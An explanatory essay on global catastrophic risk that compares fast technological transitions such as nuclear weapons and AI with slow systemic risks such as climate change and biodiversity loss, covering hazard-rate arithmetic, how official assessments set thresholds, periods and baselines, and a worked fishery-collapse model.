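# Comparing the catastrophic risks of rapid technological change with those of slower systemic change

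## The two kinds of risk and why they are compared

A global catastrophic risk is a danger that could seriously harm civilization or set it back worldwide. Some of these dangers start with a fast transition, in which technology takes only a few years to change what people or states can do, while laws, defences and habits usually adapt more slowly. Nuclear weapons brought such a change. Engineered pathogens could bring another, as could transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as agriculture or the industrial revolution did. Other dangers are slow systemic risks, such as climate change, biodiversity loss and the decay of political institutions, which accumulate over decades in connected natural or social systems. Governments and researchers have limited money and attention, so it matters which kind of risk threatens the larger disruption.

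Nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide illustrate the contrast. The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945. By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had enormous destructive power, and Britain was acquiring its own. The mathematician John von Neumann feared, in his June 1955 *Fortune* essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side could devise a countermeasure. Carbon dioxide from coal and oil has built up gradually since industrialization began, with each decade's emissions adding to what was already in the air. Von Neumann reckoned that industry's emissions might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and that more than half of them had come within a single generation.

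"Slow" here means slow by the standards of human affairs. A change that a government can put off addressing for several terms may be abrupt for an ecosystem. The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, pointed out that atmospheric carbon dioxide had fallen gradually over most of the Earth's history and then, within about fifty years, began to rise unusually fast.

### Basic terms

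A global catastrophe is an event or process that seriously harms civilization or sets it back worldwide. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would count. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* examines. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that people could survive such a catastrophe, for example if a collapse ruined the environment so badly that humans lived as foragers forever. For economic modelling, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) uses a simpler definition, a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently brings global welfare to about zero. The philosopher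 Hilary Greaves surveys several more definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

A hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In an earlier version of their work, Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) define it as the risk of existential catastrophe per period. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, a civilization that survives to the start of a year has about one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe before the year ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast to develop AI, distinguishes the rate from the probability, which over a short interval is roughly the rate multiplied by the length of the interval. This approximation fails when the rate is high or the interval is long. A hazard rate of 1 per year gives a 63% chance of catastrophe within the year, while the multiplication gives 100%.

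Cumulative risk, written H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. The chance of surviving the period is e to the power of minus H, so the chance of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At an assumed hazard rate of 0.1% a year for a century, H is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1, and P is about 9.5%. P is slightly below 10% because the hazard in later years applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The gap between H and P widens as the rate rises. At 1% a year over the same period, H is 1 and P is about 63%. H can exceed 1 without contradiction. In the rapid AI development scenario in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to an H of log 4, or about 1.39.

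This arithmetic lets an analyst put both kinds of risk on one scale. Suppose a new technology carries a hazard of 1% a year for ten years, after which defences catch up and the hazard drops to zero, while a slow systemic risk carries a hazard of 0.1% a year for the whole century. H is 0.1 in both cases, so each gives a 9.5% chance of catastrophe by the end of the century. They differ in when the danger falls and how long people have to respond.

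State risk grows with the time spent in a dangerous condition. Transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, however long that takes. This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between slow and fast change. Nuclear weapons arrived quickly, but the arsenals have posed a state risk ever since, because each year brings another chance of war. AI may pose both kinds of risk. In the scenario just mentioned, half of the cumulative hazard is state risk, though this is an assumption of the model and nobody has measured it.

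The last basic term is the fat tail, a probability distribution in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly as they become more extreme. Human height has a thin tail, so nobody is ten times taller than average. Disasters would have a fat tail if those killing a million people came once a decade, those killing ten million once a century, and those killing a hundred million once a millennium. Each size would then account for the same average toll of 100,000 deaths a year, and someone who looked only at the last thirty years would probably miss two thirds of the expected harm. Ord has a similar worry about technology. He told Fitch that its benefits have so far greatly exceeded its everyday risks, but that people have not lived through enough generations of technological progress to know what the once-a-century events look like.

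### Where the comparison came from

Von Neumann's essay discusses both nuclear weapons and carbon dioxide. His argument depends on the size of the Earth. Human reaction times, habits and other physical and mental limits fix the time that most processes take. Faster technology had therefore mostly widened the area over which people could trade, govern and fight in a given time, rather than shortening political and economic processes. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, new territory and wider political integration absorbed the resulting tensions. By the 1940s, the room for further expansion was visibly running out. The early signs were military, as even the larger countries of continental Western Europe had become too small by 1940 to stand alone as military units. Von Neumann thought nuclear weapons merely completed this trend.

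In the essay, von Neumann offered warming from carbon dioxide as a sign that people could alter the climate. He then turned directly to deliberate control, such as spreading coloured matter on ice sheets to melt them, and to the forms of warfare that such control might allow. He used both warming and the bomb to illustrate the worry that technology's reach was growing faster than people could adjust, rather than contrasting them as a slow danger and a fast one, as a present-day reader might expect. He also thought it hopeless to ban particular technologies, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. He ended by asking whether people could make the required adjustments quickly enough, and his most hopeful answer was that the species had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

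He thought deliberate climate control was probable within a few decades, but it did not arrive. His claim that reaction times are fixed does not depend on that forecast, but he asserted it without testing it, and laws and institutions can change their pace in ways that reflexes cannot. The comparison between the two kinds of risk depends partly on how much they can change it.

Seventeen years later, *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows and colleagues, 1972) examined the slow dangers. The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, officials and industrialists, had asked a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study the world's long-term problems. The team used a computer model to follow five trends that develop over decades or centuries: industrialization, population growth, malnutrition, resource depletion and environmental deterioration. They concluded that if the growth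 trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was overshoot followed by "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.

*The Limits to Growth* uses a children's riddle to show how suddenly exponential growth can reach a limit. A water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in 30 days. Its owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29, with one day left. Damage from a slow build-up may therefore come suddenly, and a comparison of the two kinds of risk would be flawed from the start if it assumed otherwise.

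The 1972 model left out wars and epidemics, according to EBSCO's *Club of Rome Issues The Limits to Growth*, so it could not be used to compare resource depletion with a nuclear exchange. It also used "collapse" in a milder sense than many readers assumed. Herrington (2022), who compared the model's scenarios with later data, explains that the word meant later generations would be significantly worse off than earlier ones, not that humankind would end. Such a collapse could well be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if it were irreversible.

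The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) bases its classification on this difference. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly), and reserved the term "existential" for those that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He classed moderate global warming and threats to biodiversity as global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from them. He then separated "bangs", relatively sudden disasters that cause extinction, from "crunches", in which people live on but never regain or surpass their present technology. His list of bangs began with misused nanotechnology and nuclear war and ended with runaway warming. Ecological destruction and resource depletion came first among the crunches, which he judged much less probable than bangs.

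Bostrom's support for that ranking is uneven. He observed that natural dangers had not killed off our species in hundreds of thousands of years, while modern civilization was doing things never done on Earth before. This is a decent reason to rank human-made dangers above natural ones, but not to rank fast dangers above slow ones, because burning fossil fuels on a planetary scale is also new and human-made. To rank fast dangers higher, he relied on his own judgement of each scenario, and he presented his ordering of the bangs as a basis for discussion. He added that crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

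*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, criticizes Bostrom for setting the threshold unnecessarily high, so that it excludes mass suffering on a planetary scale if humanity survives. Bostrom had written that an endurable risk is not necessarily acceptable or minor. Still, the objection has some force for the comparison of fast and slow risks, because a high threshold excludes most slow dangers before anyone has estimated their probability.

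Rees put technology at the centre for another reason, which was that it spreads destructive power to more and more people. In the twentieth century, a few leaders could have destroyed civilization. Rees feared that in the twenty-first, ordinary citizens might gain the same power, and that one person's error could then be enough. He thought it more likely that individuals would first cause repeated smaller disasters until society "corrodes and regresses", in which case a fast technology would cause a slow institutional decline. In his book *Our Final Century*, he gave present civilization no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Crispin Tickell, in his review of the book, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, doubted the figure and expressed more faith in human ingenuity. In a later interview, partly reproduced by CSER, the Cambridge research centre he co-founded, Rees still called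 human ingenuity the biggest threat but listed the pressure of human numbers first among his reasons for expecting serious setbacks.

Ord continued the argument in *The Precipice* (2020). He told Fitch that the atomic bomb first raised the risks humanity poses to itself above the natural background. Climate change then added to those risks, and he expected engineered pandemics and AI that does not share human aims to add more over the next hundred years. He put the total risk for this century at 1 in 6, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. When he began the book, he thought he could rule out climate change as an existential risk. He found that he could not quite do so, though he saw no clear way for it to cause extinction or a permanent collapse. He thought it mattered more as a risk factor, which raises the chance of a catastrophe with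 another direct cause. For example, it could leave states quarrelling and less prepared when another danger arrives.

### The main positions and the order of an assessment

Bostrom and Ord both hold that new technology accounts for most of the probability of the worst outcomes. Others reply that researchers have studied slow environmental collapse too little for anyone to rank it low. Ord partly agrees, having told Fitch that people talk too little about the chance of warming well above six degrees Celsius. Meadows and colleagues had suggested a reason in 1972, when they wrote that the wider and more distant a problem is, the fewer people try to solve it. A third group argues that the two kinds of risk cannot be separated, because each worsens the other and they often share causes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, for example, cite a common claim that lists climate change beside nuclear weapons,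 biotechnology and AI as dangers that technological progress has brought. Some researchers also expect AI to spread slowly enough for societies to manage it as they managed earlier technologies, in which case the transition would hardly be fast.

Part of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Rees's even odds concern the survival of present civilization, while Ord's 1 in 6 concerns the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a person could consistently accept both figures. Assessors therefore have to define the question before estimating probabilities, and they follow the steps below in order.

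1. Fix the outcome, the period and the scale. Ten million deaths by 2050 and human extinction by 2200 call for different evidence and may give opposite rankings.
2. Trace the mechanisms, from the first cause to the catastrophe, for the slow risk and for the fast one. A chain with a missing link deserves a lower probability than its frightening end would suggest.
3. Work out what speed adds, apart from how dangerous the same change would be at a gentler pace.
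4. Estimate the probabilities, using hazard rates where there is a record and structured expert judgement where there is none.
5. Handle the tails, since a small chance of an extreme outcome can outweigh everything in the middle of the distribution.
6. Allow for interactions, so that a danger which mainly makes others worse gets its due and no harm enters the total twice.
7. Compare the two, and state which assumptions would reverse the ranking if they turned out to be wrong.

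## Choosing the outcome, the period and the scale

Official assessments differ widely in how they treat AI and biodiversity loss. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ranks biodiversity loss second and AI fifth in severity over the next ten years, but 26th and 30th over the next two. Respondents to the survey behind the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* (2024) ranked biodiversity decline sixth out of 28 risks and AI 17th. The UK government lists both as long-term challenges without ranking them. When the United States Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risk in 2022, it named emerging technologies as an example but did not mention biodiversity loss.

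Much of this disagreement comes from the assessors' different choices of harm threshold, period and baseline, and has little to do with evidence about AI or ecosystems. Those choices determined much of the ranking in advance.

The World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts to estimate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk over two years and over ten. The United Nations gathered 1,111 usable responses from 136 countries between February and May 2024. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050, and how severe the harm would be. The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score.

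In 2024, the research organization RAND produced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* for the US Department of Homeland Security. It covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND described each hazard's consequences and likelihood, and the quality of the evidence on it, instead of asking people to rank the hazards.

The UK's National Risk Register covers acute risks, meaning events severe enough to need an emergency response. The UK Government's separate *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which erode the economy, communities, way of life or national security over a longer time.

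| Assessment | Area and period | What the assessors judged | Result for AI | Result for slow environmental risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Government | UK, medium to long term | Lasting challenges to the country | Chronic, unranked | Climate change and biodiversity loss both chronic, unranked |
| World Economic Forum | World, two and ten years | Likely severity | 30th, then 5th | Biodiversity loss 26th, then 2nd |
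| United Nations | World, to 2050 | Likelihood combined with severity | 17th | Climate inaction 1st, biodiversity decline 6th |
| RAND | World, 30 years under the law | Serious harm to civilization | Likelihood deeply uncertain | Warming above 4°C less than 1% likely; biodiversity loss not among the six hazards |

### How bad the outcome has to be

Definitions of existential risk differ on whether it includes anything besides extinction, the strictest threshold in use. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Bostrom and Ord also include outcomes that people survive without hope of recovery, such as Ord's example of people who remain foragers forever. The U.S. definition excludes that outcome, just as it excludes a disaster from which civilization recovers within a generation. This narrower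 definition is especially likely to exclude slow environmental dangers, because it is hard to see how warming alone would kill everyone.

RAND notes that some researchers define human extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining, while others define it as no one remaining.

The usual argument for such a strict threshold concerns people who do not exist yet. RAND estimates that an asteroid large enough to cause global devastation hits about once every 10 million years. If one killed all eight billion people now alive, the average toll would be 800 deaths a year, fewer than many ordinary hazards cause. But in setting out the utilitarian case for giving priority to extreme risks, RAND mentions that perhaps 80 trillion more people could live in the future. If extinction also prevents those lives, the average loss becomes eight million lives a year, ten thousand times larger, even though the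 probability of an impact is the same.

The same multiplication would rank almost any hazard that could lead to extinction above almost any hazard that could not. The ranking would then depend on an estimate of future population that holds only under certain assumptions, and often on tiny probabilities that nobody can check. An analyst may have good reasons to count future people, but it is better to do so in a separate comparison, where readers can see how much difference it makes, than to choose a threshold that assumes the answer.

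Thresholds based on deaths are easier to check, but they vary widely. RAND cites a paper written for the United Nations disaster-reduction office that sets the threshold at more than 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 meets it, as do several wars and famines. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which specialists and trained forecasters estimated such risks, used a much higher threshold. By the usual account of its rules, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of people died within five years. In a population of eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths, eighty times the UN paper's death threshold.

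The five-year limit can exclude slow harm altogether. If failing harvests and the conflicts they cause killed 900 million people at a steady rate over fifty years, 18 million would die each year and 90 million in any five-year window, or a little over 1% of the population. That is far below 10%, so the forecasters would have to record that no catastrophe took place, although they would count a pandemic that killed the same number in four years.

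A time limit makes sense because deaths from ordinary causes add up over time. Cardiovascular disease kills more than 20 million people a year, according to figures that RAND cites, and over fifty years that comes to more than a billion. A threshold of 800 million deaths with no time limit would therefore classify it as a global catastrophe. But an analyst can avoid this problem without a short window by counting only deaths above the number expected without the hazard. The count then includes all the deaths from the fifty-year famine but excludes those from cardiovascular disease, except for any increase that the famine causes.

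Definitions can also exclude slow harm by using the word "event". The threshold of 10 million deaths has no time limit, but RAND interprets it as excluding gradual processes, including the continuing harm from climate change. RAND reasons that the threshold evidently does not cover cancer or heart disease, so it must refer to new events that begin suddenly.

Congress used similar language. Its definition of global catastrophic risk in the U.S. Code refers to "events or incidents", and its climate example is "sudden and severe changes". Congress did allow that a catastrophic incident may have a sustained national impact over a prolonged period, so the consequences can be slow, but an incident has to come first. The hazards in the definition are only examples, and an assessor could lawfully add biodiversity loss. RAND, however, studied the six that Congress listed.

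RAND tried to correct for this. It said it would include slower forms of widespread harm and consider well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. Even its example of a slow catastrophe involves AI. People might keep building AI into critical infrastructure until the accumulated harm brought civilization down. But RAND also defined the collapse of civilization as a "relatively rapid process", so it is somewhat unclear whether a decline over a century would count as a collapse.

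A low threshold has the reverse effect and favours dangers already under way. The United Nations defined a global risk as an event or condition with a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet. By that standard, 70% of respondents thought that climate inaction was already having its effect in 2024, which made it hard to rate as unlikely. The largest group of respondents, 42%, expected harm from AI within one to seven years, so AI could still be rated unlikely.

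The UN's rating scale also makes it hard for extreme outcomes to stand out. The highest severity score was 7, for an "extremely severe impact", which a respondent could reasonably give both to a famine that killed 20 million people and to human extinction. A longer scale would probably not fully solve this, because the psychologist Paul Slovic, whom RAND cites, found that people respond less to each further increase in a harm's size, so ratings would still flatten towards the top. The likelihood scale has the same weakness, since a chance of one in ten is a thousand times a chance of one in ten thousand, but their scores can differ by a factor of seven at most. This may help explain why the UN's 28 importance scores all fall between 23.4 and 37.2.

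Some analysts prefer thresholds that do not count deaths. A threshold of lasting lost welfare covers chronic illness, displacement and poverty, which a slow decline could cause on a large scale with few deaths attributable to it. If the analyst counts self-government as part of welfare, it also covers a world where most people live comfortably but have lost control of their societies to machines or to whoever owns them. A threshold of lost species or ecosystems would put biodiversity loss first almost by definition, and AI would hardly register except through its demand for energy and minerals. These are all legitimate concerns, but an analyst who measures one danger in species and the other in human lives cannot say which is larger.

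### Two years, ten years or a century

Consider again the two assumed hazards from the previous section: a new technology with a hazard rate of 1% a year for ten years and zero afterwards, and a slow systemic risk with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, which now continues indefinitely. These are the chances of catastrophe by the end of each period:

| Period | New technology | Slow systemic risk |
|---|---:|---:|
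| 2 years | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 10 years | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 200 years | 9.5% | 18.1% |

The technology looks ten times as dangerous as the slow risk over a decade, but the slow risk looks almost twice as dangerous over two centuries, even though neither hazard rate changed. Someone could therefore get the answer they wanted by choosing the period.

Short periods favour whatever is already dangerous, whether it arrived quickly or slowly, so the pattern in this table, where a short period favours the fast danger, does not always hold. In the World Economic Forum rankings, AI is 25 places higher on the ten-year list than on the two-year list. The Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's dangers as still fairly distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. The rise fits the arithmetic if the dangerous decade has not begun. If the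 technology's hazard starts five years from now, for example, its chance of causing a catastrophe is zero over two years and 4.9% over ten.

Lengthening the period also changed the comparison between AI and biodiversity loss less than the jump in the rankings suggests. Biodiversity loss ranked above AI over both two and ten years. Over the longer period, both overtook more immediate problems, especially "geoeconomic confrontation" (the use of trade, investment and sanctions as weapons), which fell from first to 19th.

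The wording of the question may affect a risk's rank as much as the number of years does. The Forum also asked respondents to name the one risk most likely to set off a material global crisis in 2026, and AI came eighth. It ranked 30th over two years and fifth over ten. No plausible change in the danger over time explains that sequence. The more likely explanation is that respondents could choose only one risk for 2026, so the 4% who chose AI, roughly fifty people, were enough to put it eighth. The two-year and ten-year rankings, by contrast, used every respondent's estimate of its severity.

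The UK Government avoids choosing an exact period by sorting the risks into two lists, acute and chronic. A risk is acute if it would need an emergency response, so the lists do not correspond to fast and slow change. Either AI or engineering biology could produce a fast transition, but the government classes both as chronic because they are ongoing conditions that can make emergencies such as cyberattacks or outbreaks more likely.

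The drawback is that the two lists have no common scale. The chronic analysis uses scenarios, workshops and maps of how risks affect one another, on the grounds that conventional estimates of probability and impact work poorly for systemic, enduring risks. This avoids inventing precise numbers, but readers can't use the two documents to decide whether biodiversity loss outranks an acute outbreak of disease. The analysis could have kept the scenarios and also estimated the chance that each chronic risk would pass a stated threshold by a stated date. Even a wide range would have allowed a rough comparison.

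Long-range registers can also overlook rare catastrophes, because even ten years, a long time for a planner, is too short for one to be likely. RAND puts the annual probability of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 1 in 1,500 over ten years, 1 in 500 over thirty years and 1 in 150 over a century. Someone asked about the likely impact of supereruptions by 2036 could honestly answer that there will be none. The World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking placed natural disasters unrelated to weather 33rd. The UN ranked "space-based events", which include asteroid impacts, last.

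The more serious omission is nuclear war. The Forum's respondents overall did not put weapons of mass destruction or war between states in the ten-year top ten, although some groups did, such as the under-30s for weapons and academics for war. RAND reports that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and that estimates of its probability this century range from negligible to more than 80%. At a constant hazard rate, 80% over a century implies about 15% over ten years and 3% over two. Most experts would put the hazard lower, but even a tenth of it would be hard to justify leaving out of a list of the most severe risks. If respondents think only about the most likely next decade, they will picture one without a nuclear war, and the survey will miss the small chance of a very large loss.

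Congress guarded against this better than the surveys did. Under the U.S. Code, the assessment must include expert estimates of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where feasible, and a comprehensive list of threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". It must also forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The direction of a risk is easily confused with its size, but a rising risk can still be smaller than a constant one. RAND expected the risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids to stay constant or fall over the coming decade, and the risk from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war to rise. For AI, it found the uncertainty too large to determine the extent of any change with confidence.

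### The world to compare with

The harm from a catastrophe can be measured only against an alternative future, and the analyst has to choose which one. Comparing the future under current policy with one in which the hazard does not exist gives the hazard's whole burden, while comparing it with the future under the best policy that people could realistically adopt gives the avoidable part.

The two baselines can produce opposite rankings. Suppose a slow hazard will kill four million people a year for fifty years under current policy, or 200 million in all, and the best available policy would reduce this to three million a year. A fast hazard has a 10% chance of killing a billion people, which is 100 million deaths on average, and good policy could cut the chance to 2%. Compared with a world without the hazard, the slow hazard causes twice as many deaths on average as the fast one. But better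 policy would save 50 million lives from the slow hazard and an average of 80 million from the fast one. The first comparison shows which hazard is worse, but decisions about where to spend money should use the second, along with the cost of each policy.

The UN's survey mixes the baselines but doesn't disclose this. Its top-ranked risk is climate change *inaction*, which it defines as the failure or reluctance of people, governments and organizations to take substantial measures. Respondents who rated it were judging a world in which policy had failed. The entry for AI covers the adverse effects of progress in AI, whatever governments do, so respondents could imagine good regulation or none. This difference may explain some of the gap between climate inaction in first place and AI in 17th, but we can't tell from the survey how much.

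Current policy is a hard baseline to apply to AI, even when an analyst chooses it deliberately. RAND concluded that the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe depends on human decisions about the safety and use of the systems. A forecaster who gives a single probability has therefore already guessed how governments and companies will respond. Climate projections often hold policy fixed at its present level. Comparing such a projection with an AI forecast that assumes vigorous action would exaggerate the relative risk from climate change, and the reverse mismatch would exaggerate the relative risk from AI. Analysts can look for these mismatches by checking what each figure assumes people will do once the danger becomes obvious.

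Removing a hazard from the imagined world can remove its benefits too. A world without AI would lack whatever AI contributes to medicine or to forecasting disasters, and a world that had never burned fossil fuels would be poorer in ways that affect health. RAND quotes the US National Intelligence Council's observation that technology helps both to create and to mitigate existential risks. An analyst who subtracts the benefits on one side of the comparison must also subtract them on the other. For most purposes, reporting the harm first and the benefits separately is clearer, because a single average can hide both a small chance of ruin and a large everyday gain.

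The baseline also determines whether present suffering gets attention. An assessor who excludes deaths that already occur every year can identify new threats to civilization, as RAND needed to do. But RAND also quotes a warning from Bostrom and his co-editor Milan Ćirković that it would be perverse if the study of possible catastrophes drained attention from actual ones. Biodiversity loss is both a present and a future harm. If analysts treat today's damaged ecosystems as normal, they count only further damage, and each new assessment starts from a lower baseline than the last.

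### What counts as one risk, and for whom

Half of the top ten risks in the World Economic Forum's ten-year ranking are environmental: extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems, shortages of natural resources, and pollution. This is strong evidence of concern about the environment, but weaker evidence that the environment is a larger danger than technology, because the count depends on how the Forum divided risks into categories. If the Forum had listed AI-assisted weapons, AI-driven unemployment and loss of control over AI separately, technology might have filled more of the top ten, or each entry might have ranked lower, and we can't tell which from the ranking.

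Assessors also use the same name for different things. The UN's entry for AI includes bias, inequality and misinformation. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) covers five risks, and its entry for AI concerns military decision-making. RAND includes AI's tendency to worsen nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and to destabilize economies and governments, as well as the possibility that humans lose power over their own affairs. It adds that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling for judging any of this. Ranking AI 17th in one assessment and calling it a potential destroyer of civilization in another may both be fair, because the assessors were looking at different things.

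A list of hazards can even omit a danger because its compilers consider it too pervasive. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identified ten of 302 hazards as capable of escalating into a global catastrophe. The ten don't include climate change or AI, which the Council classed separately as the most "transformative processes", able to create or amplify other hazards. A reader who saw only the list of ten could wrongly conclude that the two subjects most often compared don't matter.

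Geographic scale also affects how a risk ranks. RAND judged a 2°C rise in temperature to be likely, and to be catastrophic locally or regionally but not globally. It put the probability of warming above 4°C at less than 1%. A global threshold therefore gives climate change a low rank, because 2°C of warming falls below it and warming above 4°C, which might meet it, is improbable. Yet people in a region that 2°C of warming would make unlivable are likely to face a catastrophe. The UK's lists have the opposite limitation. They cover danger to one country, so an ecological collapse elsewhere counts mainly through its effects on trade, migration and security. Neither scale is wrong, but an analyst who uses the global one should still report who bears the regional losses.

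### A specification to fill in first

An analyst can prevent most of these errors by writing a specification before looking at any estimates and applying all of it to both dangers. The specification below is one option for a comparison over a century. It weights all deaths in the period equally and keeps extinction as a separate result.

| Item | What to decide | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The kind of harm and its minimum size | At least 800 million deaths above the baseline |
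| Time allowed for the harm | A short window or the whole period | The whole period, noting any five years with more than half of the deaths |
| Period | The first and last year | 2027 to 2126 |
| Area | The world, a region or one country | The world, with losses also shown by region |
| Baseline | The future without the hazard, or with better policy | A future without the hazard; policies of January 2027 otherwise continue |
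| Boundaries | What belongs to each danger | Harms with both causes go in a separate column |
| Measure | Probability, average loss or both | Chance of reaching the threshold, and average deaths |
| Stricter outcome | A second threshold to test the ranking | Human extinction, with the number of survivors that still counts |

Most published estimates will not match every line. When an estimate uses a different period or threshold, the analyst should either convert it and state the assumption used, such as a constant hazard rate, or leave the cell empty. A probability of extinction by 2100 cannot be compared with a ranking of severity by 2036, because no calculation can convert one into the other.

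## Tracing how a slow systemic risk becomes a catastrophe

After fixing the outcome and the period, an analyst explains how a slow danger could lead to that outcome. The usual account has five steps. First, something harmful builds up, such as carbon dioxide in the air, or a useful resource runs down, such as groundwater. Second, the effects arrive late, so few people notice them while the damage is still cheap to prevent. Third, the system loses resilience, which is its ability to absorb a shock and keep working. Fourth, it crosses a tipping point, beyond which a small further change moves it into a different state that is hard to reverse. Fifth, the damage spreads through food, trade, migration and conflict to people far from where it began.

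There is strong evidence for the early steps by which a slow systemic risk becomes a catastrophe, but little evidence for the late ones. This matters when comparing slow risks with those of rapid technological change, because only the late steps could kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Growth, limits and delay

A stock, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, rises whenever more flows in than flows out. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026) reports that the concentration of carbon dioxide reached 425.6 parts per million in 2025, 15.6 more than in 2019. If emissions fell by a tenth, the concentration would still rise, but more slowly, because land and sea would still absorb less than people emit.

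People consume 458 cubic kilometres more water a year than can be sustainably supplied, according to research described in Down To Earth's *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*. The excess can come only from reserves such as groundwater, and a farmer with a deep well may notice no change until the well runs dry.

Overshoot happens when something grows past the level that its surroundings can support indefinitely. It requires growth, a limit and a delay. Without the delay, growth would slow and level off near the limit. Because the effects of approaching the limit come late, growth continues past it for a while by drawing down stored resources, and then has to reverse. Meadows and colleagues gave the example of the pesticide DDT, which passes slowly from fields through rivers and the sea into fish. In their simulation, world use of DDT began to fall in 1970, but the amount in fish kept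 rising for more than a decade.

Climate delays are longer. Heat takes about 25 years to travel from the ocean's surface to a depth of 2,000 metres, Down To Earth reports, and emissions up to 2050 under current policies could commit the world to another 300 millimetres of sea-level rise by 2300. A government that waits for damage before acting will therefore face more damage than is visible when it acts.

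Herrington checked four scenarios from *The Limits to Growth* against later data on measures such as population, food, industrial output and pollution. In the two that fitted best, food and industrial output stop growing within about a decade and then decline. Pollution causes a collapse in one of these, while new technology keeps the decline milder in the other. The scenario with the smallest declines fitted worst, but the differences in fit were often still small.

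Herrington's comparison is weak evidence for a coming collapse because the data come almost entirely from the growth phase, when the scenarios look similar. A model without a collapse could fit that phase just as well.

### A fish stock that looks almost stable

A growth phase, or even a calm phase, may reveal little, as a simple calculation with assumed numbers shows. Let N be the size of a fish stock in waters that can support at most 100. Each year the stock grows by 0.5N(1 − N/100). Growth is zero when N is 100, because the fish are too crowded to increase, and greatest when N is 50, at 12.5 a year. The most a fleet could harvest each year indefinitely is therefore 12.5.

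Suppose that the fleet takes 13 a year from a full stock. The yearly change is:

dN/dt = 0.5N(1 − N/100) − 13 = −0.005[(N − 50)² + 100]

The right-hand side is negative for every N, so the stock never stops shrinking. But it shrinks by 13 a year at the start and by only 0.5 a year when it is half full. Integrating the equation gives about 55 years from full to empty, which divide up as follows:

| Size of stock | Time taken | Average loss a year |
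|---|---:|---:|
| 100 to 60 | 12 years | 3.4 |
| 60 to 40 | 31 years | 0.6 |
| 40 to 0 | 12 years | 3.4 |

An inspector arriving in year 25 would find that the stock had dropped quickly when fishing began and had then apparently settled. It would still be shrinking by about 1% a year, but a survey with a 10% margin of error could miss that for a long time. The catch would be unchanged, and nothing in the record would look like the start of a collapse, even though the stock would have only thirty years left.

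If the fleet took 12 a year instead of 13, about 8% less, the early record would look much the same, but the stock would settle at 60 instead of falling to zero.

The same equation shows how the stock loses resilience. At a harvest of 12, growth equals the catch at two stock sizes, 60 and 40. If a shock leaves the stock above 40, it recovers to 60. If a shock pushes it below 40 and the fleet keeps taking 12, it dwindles to nothing, so 40 is a tipping point. At a harvest of 10, the stock settles at about 72 and the tipping point is about 28. If a disease then kills 40% of the fish, the stock under the lighter harvest falls from 72 to 43 and recovers, while the stock under the heavier one falls from 60 to 36 and is lost. Raising the catch from 10 to 12 gives the fleet a fifth more fish but shrinks the margin of safety, the gap between the stock and its tipping point, by more than half, from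 about 44 to 20.

The size of the stock is thus a poor warning sign. Comparing the catch with the growth is better because it reveals the deficit from the first year, though growth is harder to measure than size. Another warning sign is slower recovery. After a small disturbance, the stock takes about 4.5 years to recover nearly two thirds of its loss at a harvest of 10, and 10 years at a harvest of 12. Researchers look for this slowing in real ecosystems, but they need long records to find it.

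Acting later also requires a larger change. When the stock in the first example reaches 40, the fleet could save it by cutting its catch from 13 to just under 12. About nine years later, the stock is down to 20 and the catch has to fall below 8. After another year and a half, the stock is down to 10 and the catch has to fall below 4.5, a cut of 65%.

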